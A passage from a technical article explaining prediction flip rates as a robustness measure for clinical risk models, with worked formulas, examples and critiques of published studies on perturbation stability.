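In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) studied changes that are not designed to fool a model. Their ImageNet-P benchmark applies ten of them, such as slight rotation, brightness changes and snow. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames, and the "flip probability" is the share of frames on which the network's label changes. They compare each frame with the one before it, except for random noise, where they compare each frame with the original photograph, as in the PFR.

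Hendrycks and Dietterich then divide the result by the flip probability of AlexNet, an older network, on the same perturbation. They call this ratio the "flip rate", so a flip rate of 0.5 in their paper means that a model's predictions flip half as often as AlexNet's, not that they flip in half of the images. The division stops the harshest perturbations from dominating the average. The PSS is not adjusted this way, so one perturbation with a very high PFR can determine most of the score.

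Their formal definition also accounts for how often each perturbation occurs in the real world, although the benchmark's final score is a plain average. The PSS is a plain average too, so it gives a coding change that happens once in decades the same weight as a rounding error that happens every day.

Software for testing attacks often includes a similar count. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) treats an attack as successful if the prediction changes, regardless of the true label, though its "empirical robustness" measure averages the size of the successful perturbations rather than counting them. AURORA, a tool for tabular data that Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, reports the share of predictions that differ between the original and altered rows. This is a flip rate, but its name in the tool is "misclassification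 rate". The name is misleading because the calculation uses no true labels, and Silva and colleagues note that it does not indicate whether the new prediction is correct. In MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.evaluations.attack_evaluation*, a function with almost the same name does compare the new predictions with the true labels, so comparing published rates requires checking their formulas as well as their names.

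### Variants

A PFR describes one strength of perturbation. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that results at a few chosen strengths can be incomplete, so it plots accuracy or attack success over a whole range. We can plot the PFR in the same way. In the example, lowering every creatinine result by 0.05 mg/dL flips no predictions, 0.10 flips patient 6's, and 0.20 flips patient 5's as well. After that, the PFR stays at 0.20 until the results are almost 1 mg/dL too low, when patient 4 loses the flag. Bellibatlu and colleagues made a rougher version of this curve with four levels of random noise, and the PSS rose from 0 to about 10%.

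Another variant counts only patients for whom the model was right at first. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of rate in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*. They asked four AI models to tell two types of brain tumour apart on MRI scans. Reversing the order of the images changed between 5.6% and 48.9% of the answers, depending on the model and the type of scan. Some of those changes could have corrected a mistake, so the researchers also define a "conditional degradation rate", the share of initially correct answers that become wrong or "unsure". HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of another testing toolkit, similarly distinguishes performance on all samples from performance on those that the model first got right.

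Suppose patients 1, 3 and 5 return to hospital within 30 days. The model's original decisions are then right for seven of the ten patients. With the new creatinine test, patient 5 no longer gets a useful call and patient 6 no longer gets an unnecessary one. The PFR is 0.20, the conditional rate is 1/7, or about 0.14, and accuracy is still 70%.

The conditional rate suits risk models with a low threshold poorly. If the model is well calibrated, about four in five patients who score just above 0.20 will not return. Flagging them counts as a mistake, so the conditional rate excludes the flip if they lose the flag. Most patients just below the threshold will not return either, but leaving them unflagged counts as correct, so the rate includes most of the flips in which they gain a flag. The rate therefore leaves out most of the lost phone calls, even though the hospital chose its threshold knowing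 that many calls would be unnecessary.

AURORA also includes a version that gives less weight to unrealistic changes. In a test on network traffic, one attack changed 81.8% of a model's predictions, but mostly by creating impossible rows, such as connections with huge numbers in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. The adjustment reduced the rate to 0.12%. When Silva and colleagues made the attack follow the rules of the table, it changed 42.9% of predictions, and the adjustment did not change that figure.

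Testers can also ignore the threshold and average the absolute change in each patient's score. In the example, losing the diabetes code changes the scores slightly more on average than the new creatinine test (0.018 against 0.016) but causes half as many flips. The average change is useful if doctors see the risk itself, or if the hospital hasn't chosen a threshold yet. It is less suitable for comparing models. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided predicted probabilities in their benchmark because models differ in calibration. If a developer divided every score by 100, the average change would shrink by a factor of 100, but the model would be no more stable.

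Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, measure both flips and the variance of the scores. They used an image generator to make 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, and checked whether a model gave the same answer about fluid around the lungs. For their standard model, tested on X-rays from a different dataset, an average of 14.3% of the versions flipped the decision. When they applied the threshold to the average score of all 16 versions, the decision differed from the original for only 6.9% of the images. These rates are not strictly PFRs, because changing a patient's age or sex does not preserve the patient's clinical state.

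## What makes a flip rate high or low?

The PFR depends on how far a perturbation moves the risk scores and on how many patients score close enough to the threshold for that movement to change a decision. A simple formula combines the two and shows why the same model can look stable at one threshold and fragile at another.

### A formula for small changes

Let Δ be the change in a patient's score, f(φ(x)) − f(x). Suppose the threshold is 0.50. If a perturbation raises every score by 0.03, the patients who flip are those who originally scored between 0.47 and 0.50. If it lowers every score by 0.03, they are those who scored between 0.50 and 0.53. In both cases, the patients who flip had original scores in a strip of width |Δ| next to the threshold.

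The number of patients in the strip depends on the density of risk scores at the threshold, g(τ). A density of 3 means that each strip of width 0.01 near the threshold contains about 3% of all patients. A strip of width |Δ| therefore contains a share of about g(τ) × |Δ|. Real perturbations move some scores up and others down, by different amounts, and averaging over them gives

PFR(φ, τ) ≈ g(τ) × E|Δ|

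where E|Δ| is the mean absolute change in score among patients near the threshold.

If the density is 0.4 at a threshold of 0.5 and the mean change in score is 0.03, the PFR is about 1.2%. If the density is 3 at a threshold of 0.1, the same mean change gives a PFR of 9%. Only the first result is within the default limit of 5%.

A tester can estimate the density by dividing the near-threshold share, W_δ, by the width of the strip it covers, 2δ. If 6% of patients score within 0.05 of the threshold, the density is about 0.06/0.10 = 0.6.

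The formula leaves out patients far from the threshold because small changes cannot flip the decision for them. Miller and Blume saw this when they refitted their models. The rate at which two versions of a model disagreed about a given patient fell sharply towards zero away from the threshold.

Research on compressed language models has produced a similar formula. Compression reduces the computing resources a model needs, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, but it also slightly changes the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that answers to multiple-choice questions were most likely to change when the model's two most probable options had similar probabilities.

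Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, predicted how often a compressed model would choose a different next token (a word or part of one). The prediction is the density of near-ties multiplied by the mean change in the gap between the top two tokens, divided by two because the gap is never negative and only changes that shrink it can cause a flip. On five collections of text, the typical flip rate was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the prediction. Risk scores lie on both sides of the threshold, and changes in either direction can cause flips, so the division by two is not needed for them.

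### The same model at four thresholds

Suppose an event happens to 10% of patients, and a well-calibrated logistic regression gives them scores with the density g(s) = 9(1 − s)⁸, so most patients have low scores. A perturbation raises z by 0.2 for a random half of the patients and lowers it by 0.2 for the rest. This moves a score of s by about 0.2s(1 − s).

| Threshold | Patients flagged | Density at the threshold | Mean change in score | Approximate PFR |
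|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63% | 5.97 | 0.0095 | 5.7% |
| 0.10 | 39% | 3.87 | 0.018 | 7.0% |
| 0.20 | 13% | 1.51 | 0.032 | 4.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.2% | 0.04 | 0.050 | 0.2% |

With a limit of 5%, the model fails at the two lower thresholds and passes at the two higher ones. At 0.50, the scores near the threshold move more than anywhere else, but the PFR is almost zero because hardly any patients have scores there.

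Many software packages use 0.50 as the default threshold. For a rare outcome, testing at 0.50 usually makes a model look stable, even if the hospital plans to use a threshold of 0.10. A model that flags nobody before or after the perturbation has a PFR of zero.

The PFR also cannot exceed the share of patients flagged before the perturbation plus the share flagged after it, because a patient who flips is flagged at only one of those times. If a model flags 2% of patients both before and after, its PFR is at most 4%, so it passes the 5% limit even if the perturbation replaces every patient on the nurse's call list.

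### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the changes are small and that the density is roughly constant across the strip. It also assumes that patients just above the threshold move much like patients just below it.

The first assumption fails when changes are large. With a density of 3 and a mean change of 0.5, the formula gives an impossible PFR of 150%. A missed unit conversion that pushes every score to 1 can flip predictions only for patients whose scores started below the threshold. Felicio's harshest compression flipped 94–100% of the choices, so few more could flip.

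The second assumption matters when every change goes in the same direction. Suppose the software misses the diabetes code in the population above, which lowers z by 0.40. If the scores of patients with diabetes have the same distribution as everyone else's, the formula predicts that 9.7% of these patients will flip at a threshold of 0.20. The correct figure is 7.7%, because the density falls as scores rise above the threshold.

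If one patient in five has diabetes and a perturbation changes only those patients' records, a flip rate of 7.5% among them gives a PFR of 1.5% for the whole population, because the other patients still count in the denominator. A low PFR can therefore hide a serious problem for the patients whose records change.

Tree models cause a different problem because their scores can jump. For example, a tree with a single split might give a risk of 0.30 if creatinine is at least 1.35 mg/dL and 0.12 otherwise. No patient scores near the threshold of 0.20, so the density there is zero and the formula predicts no flips. But if every creatinine result comes out 0.1 mg/dL lower, patients between 1.35 and 1.45 fall from 0.30 to 0.12 and lose their flag. If they make up 6% of the population, the PFR is 6%. This model's flip rate depends on how many patients are close to the tree's creatinine cut-off, which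 the distribution of scores doesn't show.

A random forest's score usually changes more smoothly than a single decision tree's. In a forest of 500 trees, one tree changing its vote moves the score by only 0.002. If the trees use many different cut-offs for creatinine, a small change in creatinine moves most scores a little. But if 100 of them have a cut-off between 1.3 and 1.4, crossing that range can lower a patient's score by up to 0.20. In gradient boosting, the steps from different trees can add up in the same way.

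Such jumps may have contributed to a result from Bellibatlu and colleagues, whose XGBoost model changed its decision for 10.1% of simulated patients under the stronger of two levels of random noise. Only 3.6% of patients scored within 0.05 of the decision threshold, so at least 6.5% of patients, nearly two thirds of those who flipped, must have started farther away. The study nevertheless concludes that the instability was concentrated among patients near the threshold. Strong noise could also have caused the flips farther away without any large jumps. Tree models are not always the least stable, since a random forest had a lower PSS than both XGBoost and logistic regression in the same simulated population.

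### Harmful and corrective flips

Once a hospital knows which patients had the event, it can classify each flip as harmful if it turned a right decision into a wrong one, or corrective if it did the opposite. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call these negative and positive flips in *Positive-Congruent Training*, and use them to compare old and new versions of image recognition models.

Let H be the share of all patients with a harmful flip and C the share with a corrective flip. For a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of the two possible decisions is right, so every flip is either harmful or corrective, and

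PFR = C + H

Accuracy is the share of patients for whom the decision is right. A corrective flip adds one patient to that group, a harmful flip removes one, and a patient who does not flip changes nothing. Therefore

change in accuracy = C − H

Neither C nor H can be negative, so C − H lies between −(C + H) and C + H. The change in accuracy therefore cannot exceed the PFR in either direction, and it matches the PFR in size only when all the flips are of one kind.

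If the PFR is 1%, accuracy changes by at most one percentage point. But accuracy can stay the same even when the PFR is high. Suppose a model is right about 800 of 1,000 patients, and a perturbation flips 50 right decisions and 50 wrong ones. Its accuracy is still 80%, although 10% of patients have a different decision.

Readers can also use the two equations to calculate C and H from published results. If the PFR is 10% and accuracy rises by 2 points, then C = (10 + 2)/2 = 6% and H = (10 − 2)/2 = 4%.

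Harmful and corrective changes can almost cancel out in practice. When Khoramfar and colleagues shuffled the order of brain scan images, one model, MedGemma, changed its diagnosis for 17 of 88 patients on one type of scan. Eight changes were harmful and nine were corrective, so the number of correct diagnoses rose only from 56 to 57. Yan and colleagues describe two image recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images.

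Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern in compressed language models. In most of their comparisons, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The small change in accuracy was surprising because the models usually had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. But models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so these change more easily. In one model, compression changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which also studies compression, reports both accuracy and flips but calls accuracy the weaker signal.

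For a well-calibrated risk model, the split between harmful and corrective flips depends on the threshold. At τ = 0.50, about half of the patients near the threshold will have the event, so about half of the flips are harmful. Accuracy then barely changes, no matter how many predictions flip.

At τ = 0.20, the direction of the flips affects accuracy. If 100 patients just above the threshold lose their flag, about 80 of them would not have returned to hospital. Those flips correct errors and the other 20 or so introduce them, so a laboratory test that reads too low can raise the model's accuracy.

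The hospital is no better off, though. At this threshold, the benefit of one useful call offsets the burden of four unnecessary ones, so avoiding 80 unnecessary calls only just makes up for losing 20 useful ones. Flips very close to the threshold do little harm on average because the two choices were nearly equally good.

The harm from a flip rises with the patient's distance from the threshold. If the 67-year-old woman's score of 0.214 is her true risk, losing her call does as much harm as 4 × 0.214 − 0.786 = 0.07 unnecessary calls. For a patient with a risk of 0.40, the harm is 4 × 0.40 − 0.60 = 1.0, about fourteen times as much. Each counts as one flip in the PFR. A model whose scores jump could therefore do more harm than a smoother model with the same PFR, because more of its flips may come from patients well above the threshold.

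### One average for several perturbations

The PSS averages the flip rates of a whole battery, which can hide one damaging perturbation among several mild ones. Suppose a hospital tests two models on the same 1,000 patients, with these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flips from lost diabetes codes | 120 | 50 |
| Flips from rounded ages | 20 | 50 |
| Flips from noise in creatinine | 10 | 40 |
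| Flips from rounded blood pressure | 10 | 40 |
| Flips from shifted admission dates | 0 | 40 |
| Mean flip rate (PSS) | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| Highest flip rate | 12% | 5% |
| Patients who flip at least once | 14% | 9% |

Both models pass the 5% limit for the PSS, and A looks better on that measure but is worse on the other two. Calculating the last row requires patient-level results, because the same patient can flip under several perturbations. In model A, 20 of the 40 flips from the milder perturbations affect patients who also flip when their diabetes code is lost. The other 20 each add one patient to the 120 who flip when the code is lost, for a total of 140. In model B, the 220 flips affect only 90 patients. The last row is also the share of patients whose decision an adversary could change by choosing a perturbation from this battery.

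For any battery of perturbations, the mean flip rate (the PSS) is at most as large as the highest flip rate, which is at most as large as the share of patients who flip at least once. That share cannot exceed the sum of the flip rates, which is the PSS times the number of perturbations. One perturbation can therefore have a flip rate far above the PSS. With five perturbations and a PSS just under 5%, one perturbation could flip almost 25% of patients. With 20 perturbations and the same PSS, one could flip nearly everyone.

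The mean flip rate across perturbations has the advantage of giving a hospital one number to compare with one limit. When several models are tested on the same perturbations, ranking them by the mean also ranks them by total flips. The mean is the probability that a randomly chosen patient's prediction flips under a randomly chosen perturbation, which is useful to know if the perturbations are about equally likely to occur and equally serious.

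The mean is also less sensitive to chance than the maximum. Suppose five perturbations each have a true flip rate of 4%, and the hospital tests them on 200 patients. If the chance errors in the five results are independent, the highest result will be about 5.6% on average. The model would often fail a 5% limit on the maximum, even though all its true flip rates are below the limit. The mean of the five results would still be centred on 4%.

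Adding perturbations can raise but never lower the maximum flip rate and the share of patients whose prediction flips at least once, so a hospital that tests more thoroughly will tend to get worse results on both. Khoramfar and colleagues shuffled the images in three random orders, which changed 3.3%, 8.8% and 14.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's diagnoses on one type of scan. The mean is 8.8% and the maximum 14.4%, but a team that tried only the first order would have reported 3.3% for both.

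A hospital about to adopt ICD-10 would be wrong to choose between the two models above by their mean flip rates. When diabetes codes go missing, model A's predictions flip for 12% of patients and model B's for only 5%, so B is the safer choice if the switch could cause that error. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend finding out which perturbations cause the most flips, but as a response to a failed test. Model A passes, so a hospital that followed this advice exactly would have no reason to check which perturbations affect it most.

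## What have flip rates shown on clinical data?

Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the PSS for seven datasets. One is a synthetic cohort of 10,000 patients. Two contain real medical records, one covering 303 patients examined for heart disease in Cleveland in the 1980s and the other covering 99,492 hospital stays by people with diabetes at 130 American hospitals between 1999 and 2008. The other four are American health surveys from 2021 to 2024. The main model for every dataset was XGBoost with the same settings.

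### Four perturbations of a synthetic population

Each synthetic patient has 20 features, including age, nine chronic disease flags, and counts of earlier hospital admissions and emergency visits. The program put ten of these into a logistic formula, added random noise, and assigned the outcome to the 30% of patients with the highest scores. Bellibatlu and colleagues trained XGBoost on 8,000 patients and tested it on the other 2,000. The model's AUROC was 0.961, which they attribute to how the data were generated and not to the model's predictive ability.

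They then perturbed the test patients in four ways, with an operating threshold of 0.50.

| Perturbation | Flips among 2,000 patients | PFR | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 5% | 196 | 9.8% | 0.985 |
| Random noise, 10% | 202 | 10.1% | 0.972 |
| Age × 1.05 | 50 | 2.5% | 0.985 |
| Age × 1.06 | 68 | 3.4% | 0.984 |

The PSS is 0.064. To see how much this depends on which patients were in the test set, Bellibatlu and colleagues resampled the set 1,000 times with replacement and recalculated the score each time, which gave a 95% interval of 0.058 to 0.070. A model passes if the whole interval is below the limit of 0.05 and fails if it is entirely above; otherwise the result is inconclusive. This model fails, although all four rank correlations are above 0.95.

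The experiment included no real change of codes or units, so it doesn't support Bellibatlu and colleagues' interpretation that one patient in fifteen gets a different decision because of a change in how the record is encoded. The noise imitates imprecise measurement, and multiplying age makes the patient older. Age was the model's most important predictor, and 59% of the patients with the outcome were 75 or older, so a higher score may be the right response. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that real coding and unit changes would give different values, and their first priority for future work is a test on MIMIC-IV, a set of American hospital records that contains both ICD versions.

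The verdict also depends heavily on the mix of perturbations. With only the two noise tests, the PSS would be almost 0.10, or nearly twice the limit. With only the two age tests, it would be about 0.03. Adding three more perturbations as mild as the mildest one (2.5%) would lower the original score from 0.064 to about 0.048. The verdict would then probably be "inconclusive", since the interval would still include 0.05, and a few more mild perturbations would change it to a pass. The published interval doesn't account for the choice of perturbations, because it reflects only the choice of patients.

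### Why doubling the noise made so little difference

Doubling the noise caused six more flips, whereas it should have nearly doubled the number if flips came only from patients near the threshold. This fits the previous section's finding that most of the flips under the stronger noise came from patients further away. Because the density near the threshold is only about 0.36, a flip rate of 10.1% would require the scores there to move by 0.28 on average, which is not a small change.

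The most likely explanation is how XGBoost chooses its cut-offs. Its histogram method, the default in the version that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, places them at values that occur in the data. A tree may therefore split patients by whether their number of earlier admissions is below 1. If noise changes a patient's count from 1 to 0.99 or 0.90, the tree groups that patient with those who have had none. About half of all random errors are negative, so about half of the patients with exactly one admission cross the cut-off, however weak the noise is. Four of the model's five most important features are whole numbers that can be affected in this way: earlier admissions, emergency visits, a comorbidity score and a heart failure flag.

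This explanation assumes that the noise reached the whole-number columns, and Bellibatlu and colleagues did not test it. It would be easy to check by reducing the noise to 0.1%. The flip rate should still be close to 10% if the cut-offs are responsible, and close to zero if they are not. Rounding the counts and flags back to whole numbers after adding the noise should also remove most of the flips. If it does, much of the PSS of 0.064 comes from rows that could not occur in real hospital data, such as a patient with 0.99 admissions.

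Bellibatlu and colleagues also trained a logistic regression and a random forest of 300 trees on the same synthetic patients, and the comparison with these two models fits this account.

| Model | AUROC | PSS | Largest TFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.961 | 0.064 | 19.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.963 | 0.027 | 18.6% |
| Random forest | 0.955 | 0.019 | 30.6% |

Random forests in scikit-learn, the standard Python package, place a cut-off halfway between two neighbouring values, so the tree splits the count at 0.5. Weak noise cannot move a patient's count from 1 to below 0.5. Logistic regression has no cut-offs, and a small change in a feature always produces a small change in the sum z. Both models meet the limit of 0.05, and the XGBoost model might well have met it too if its cut-offs had been halfway between values.

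Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that stability under perturbation depends on the type of model. The gap between XGBoost and the other two models is too large to be due to chance in which patients were chosen, but with 2,000 patients, the difference of 0.008 between logistic regression and the random forest could be. They call logistic regression the least sensitive of the three, but by their own figures the random forest is. Logistic regression also had an advantage because the program used a logistic formula to decide who had the outcome. Each result comes from a single fitted model, and refitting can change which patients flip, as D'Amour and colleagues found with kidney injury models.

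The random forest has the highest TFR because it gives more patients intermediate scores, so moving the threshold affects more of them. It also has the lowest PSS because the perturbations hardly change those scores. A hospital that expects noisy data would prefer the forest, while one that expects to change its threshold often would prefer logistic regression.

### A nearly perfect score on real hospital data

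The next table compares the synthetic cohort with three of the real ones. The average flips column is the PSS multiplied by the number of test patients.

| Dataset | Outcome | Prevalence | Test rows | AUROC | PSS (95% interval) | Average flips per perturbation | Largest TFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland heart disease | Heart disease | About half | 61 | 0.867 | 0.078 (0.041–0.123) | 5 | 34.4% |
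| Synthetic | High-risk label | 30% | 2,000 | 0.961 | 0.064 (0.058–0.070) | 129 | 19.9% |
| Diabetes 130 | Readmission within 30 days | About 11% | 19,899 | 0.636 | 0.0004 (0.0002–0.0006) | 8 | 49.1% |
| National Health Interview Survey 2024 | Coronary heart disease or heart attack, ever | 7.5% | 1,950 | 0.836 | 0.011 (0.008–0.015) | 21 | 22.5% |

The Cleveland result is inconclusive, and with 61 patients a single flip changes the flip rate by 1.6 percentage points. The synthetic model fails and the other two pass.

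The Diabetes 130 model had by far the lowest PSS, at 0.0004. This is 125 times smaller than the limit of 0.05, or about two orders of magnitude, not three as Bellibatlu and colleagues state. They take the result as evidence that a model can be very stable under changes of encoding and still be unfit in other ways. The same model had the highest TFR, with 49.1% of its decisions changing when the threshold moved.

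Both results probably occur because hardly anyone scores above 0.50. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not report how many patients do, but their Brier score suggests that the number is small. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise. About 11.2% of the stays in this dataset led to a readmission within 30 days, so a model that gave every patient a risk of 0.112 would have a Brier score of 0.112 × 0.888 = 0.099. The XGBoost model's score was only slightly lower, at 0.096.

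For a well-calibrated model, the difference between these two numbers is the variance of the risk scores:

Var(f) = p(1 − p) − Brier score ≈ 0.099 − 0.096 = 0.003

where p is the prevalence. The standard deviation is therefore between 0.05 and 0.06, and a score of 0.50 is more than six standard deviations above the average. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many values of any distribution can lie that far above the mean, gives a maximum of about 3% of patients. The real share is probably much smaller. This calculation assumes good calibration, which is reasonable for XGBoost trained on about 80,000 rows with its usual objective, but not certain.

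So the PSS of 0.0004 gives little information about the model's stability. The eight flips per perturbation are also hard to judge without knowing how many patients the model flagged. Eight flips would be trivial in a list of 400 patients but could change a large part of a list of 20.

The TFR of 49.1% must come from lowering the threshold to 0.10, since raising it from 0.50 could only remove the few existing flags. About half of the patients therefore score between 0.10 and 0.50. A hospital looking for patients at risk of readmission would choose a threshold in that range, where the flip rate could be very different from the rate at 0.50. With scores this tightly packed, the density at 0.10 is likely to be around 7. Perturbations that moved the scores near that threshold by only 0.007 on average would then be enough to reach a PSS of 0.05.

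The age perturbation may not have affected this model's predictions. Bellibatlu and colleagues list the four perturbations only for the synthetic cohort, so they may have used different ones here. But if they again multiplied age by 1.05 and 1.06, they did so on a column that records age by decade. If the column contains a 7 for people in their seventies, the new values are 7.35 and 7.42. A tree trained only on whole numbers has no cut-off between 7 and 7.42, so its prediction stays the same, as it does for every other decade. Two of the four flip rates would then be zero for reasons unrelated to robustness.

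The interval of 0.0002 to 0.0006 is also somewhat too narrow because some patients had several hospital stays, and Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they resampled stays as if each belonged to a different person.

### Does the PSS follow prevalence?

Bellibatlu and colleagues report a higher PSS on the two datasets with common outcomes (0.064 and 0.078) than on the two with rarer outcomes (0.011 and 0.0004), though they do not compare PSS with prevalence themselves. At a threshold of 0.50, one would expect this difference even if all four models were equally sensitive to changes in the record.

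Prevalence alone doesn't determine PSS. Heart disease in the 2024 survey is rarer than readmission in Diabetes 130, but its PSS is more than 25 times as high. The survey model is much better at distinguishing people with the outcome from those without it (an AUROC of 0.836 against 0.636), so it gives more extreme scores. The same calculation as before puts the standard deviation of its scores at about 0.09. More people can therefore reach 0.50, and more can cross it. This means that of two models for the same rare outcome, the one that predicts worse may get the better PSS.

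Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran their tests on credit and income data, and those results do not fit the pattern. Four medical datasets are too few to establish a pattern anyway, especially as they differ in their features, their size and possibly their perturbations. These differences also make it unsafe to compare scores between datasets, so the score of 0.0004 does not show that a readmission model is 160 times as stable as the synthetic one. The simplest way to find out whether it is would be to repeat both tests at thresholds a hospital would use.

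The limit is also uncertain. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that no study has linked a particular flip rate to patient harm. They also tested the synthetic model against other limits and report that it fails at limits up to 0.05, is inconclusive at 0.075 and passes at 0.10. But by their own rule it should pass at 0.075, because its interval ends at 0.070.

### Noise in intensive care

Researchers had added noise to clinical data before the PSS existed, but they usually measured the effect on AUROC. In *Event Prediction Model Considering Time and Input Error Using Electronic Medical Records* (2021), Sung, Hahn and colleagues built models to predict death, sepsis and acute kidney injury in intensive care. They used the records of about 21,700 patients from Severance Hospital in Seoul and validated the models on another 2,487 patients from a second Korean hospital. The models used 19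 features, including six vital signs and eleven laboratory tests.

The paper's own model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads measurements in order, here one per hour since admission. The paper compared it with logistic regression and XGBoost. To imitate errors in the record, it added noise to two randomly chosen vital signs, at seven strengths from a thousandth of the feature's range to the whole range. For the LSTM, the noise affected 10% of the time series.

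At the greatest strength, the AUROC for predicting death fell by these amounts:

| Model | Fall in AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| XGBoost | 0.073 | 0.044 |
| Logistic regression | 0.270 | 0.053 |

A fall of 0.270 would bring even a perfect model's score down to 0.73. The logistic regression was the most fragile of the three models in this experiment, but on the synthetic patients it was much more stable than XGBoost. The two experiments differ in almost every way, including what they measured, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

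The comparison may also have favoured the LSTM. It receives many hourly values for each vital sign, so errors in a tenth of them leave the rest intact. If the other two models received only one value or a summary for each vital sign, the noise could have corrupted their only input for that sign. In that case, the result supports giving a model several measurements, but not necessarily using a neural network.

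Fazilati and colleagues recommend small, plausible perturbations. Noise as large as a vital sign's whole range is neither small nor plausible. It is closer to a typing error, such as entering a blood pressure of 138 as 38, than to an imprecise measurement. Typing errors happen, but software can catch many of them before they reach a model.

In a second experiment, Sung and colleagues imitated late data entry by deleting up to ten hours of measurements for two random vital signs and filling the gap with the last value before it. The average change in AUROC was almost zero for all the models. This suggests that the models still ranked patients about as well as a group, but it doesn't show whether individual alarms changed. Old values are most misleading for patients who are getting worse, and few of the patients in the average are getting worse. Sung and colleagues had set each model's alarm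 threshold to catch 85% of the events, so they could have counted the changed alarms in the same runs.

### Flip rates of up to 85% in microbiome data

Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026) found much higher flip rates in a study of gut bacteria, *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*. They tested models that use a stool sample to distinguish people with a disease from healthy controls. Each row is a person and each column is a species of microbe. The values in each row are shares that add up to 1, and most are zero, either because the person doesn't have the species or because the laboratory failed to detect it.

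The study covers six datasets. The AUROC column gives the range across the six models before any perturbation.

| Dataset | Controls / patients | Species | Protected species | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis 1 | 83 / 95 | 520 | 55 | 0.877–0.945 |
| Cirrhosis 2 | 31 / 23 | 394 | 5 | 0.772–0.959 |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 85 / 25 | 443 | 3 | 0.758–0.918 |
| Obesity | 89 / 164 | 465 | 1 | 0.620–0.704 |
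| Type 2 diabetes, China | 174 / 170 | 572 | 36 | 0.690–0.766 |
| Type 2 diabetes, European women | 43 / 53 | 381 | 18 | 0.572–0.819 |

Two of the models are a random forest and XGBoost. The other four, TabPFN, TabICL, TabDPT and ContextTab, are tabular foundation models, which learn from example patients in the prompt. Perciballi and colleagues therefore perturbed only the new patients' data and left the examples unchanged. This imitates a hospital that uses old reference data but gets its new results from a different laboratory.

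They wanted to change the data without removing the information a model needs, so they protected the most informative species. They ranked the species by how strongly each one differed between patients and controls, then removed them one at a time from the top until a random forest's AUROC had fallen by about 3 percentage points. The species removed by then were the protected ones, and their values changed only in a final rescaling that made each row sum to 1. All the other species could be perturbed.

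| Perturbation | What happens to the unprotected species | Flip rates |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removal | The most abundant species disappear, up to half the number of columns | About 55% at most for bowel disease, below 15% for every model on Cirrhosis 1 |
| Zero inflation | Small values become zero, until up to 99% of the table is zero | About 85% for ContextTab on bowel disease, below 30% for most models on obesity and Chinese diabetes |
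| Zero imputation | Zeros become values measured in other people, until as few as 1% of the table is zero | Above 50% for TabDPT on Cirrhosis 2, 15–25% for XGBoost on bowel disease and Chinese diabetes |

The 85% flip rate was the highest in the study and occurred at the strongest perturbation. It means the predicted diagnosis changed for about 94 of the 110 people in the bowel disease dataset. If ContextTab had originally flagged 25 people, the number who were ill, at least 69 others must have gained a flag.

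ContextTab's AUROC on this dataset fell by no more than 11 points, from 0.90 to about 0.79. The model could still rank patients above controls fairly well, so many of the flips must have occurred because most people's scores moved across the threshold together. In principle, a laboratory could undo some of these flips by choosing a new threshold for the new data. A flip rate of 85% with an AUROC near 0.5 would be much worse, because no threshold would separate patients from controls well.

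Zero imputation lowered AUROC the most. TabDPT lost up to 31.6 points on Cirrhosis 1 and 32.1 on Cirrhosis 2, and all six models got significantly worse on the Chinese diabetes data. Perciballi and colleagues suggest that TabDPT retrieves similar patients from its examples and no longer finds any when the zeros are gone. XGBoost was the most stable model overall.

### When a perturbation improves the model

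Perciballi and colleagues write in their abstract that all three perturbations make the models worse across datasets, but their detailed results include several improvements. Zero inflation raised TabDPT's AUROC by up to 19.7 points on the European diabetes data, 13.6 on Cirrhosis 2 and 8.8 on the Chinese diabetes data. Removing abundant species improved the random forest by an average of 7.4 points on the European diabetes data and XGBoost by 5.9.

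TabDPT had the most room to improve because its original AUROC on the European diabetes data was 0.572, the lowest of the six models and hardly better than chance. It accepts only 100 features, so it has to compress a table of several hundred species. Perciballi and colleagues think that a table with more zeros is closer to the data TabDPT was trained on. They attribute the tree models' gains to the loss of abundant but noisy species that had led to wrong predictions.

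The improvement in XGBoost could also be luck. The European diabetes dataset has only 96 people, and XGBoost's AUROC on it already varied by almost 14 points between splits of the data. Perciballi and colleagues tested ten levels of feature removal on each of six datasets, and found significant changes for XGBoost only on this one. With 60 tests at the 5% level, about three would be significant by chance. TabDPT's gains are more convincing because eleven of its results were significant under zero inflation.

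In all these cases, the AUROC rose so much that some of the flips must have corrected wrong predictions. A high flip rate alone would have suggested that the perturbed data were a problem for TabDPT, but the model performed worse on the original data.

### Were the other species really uninformative?

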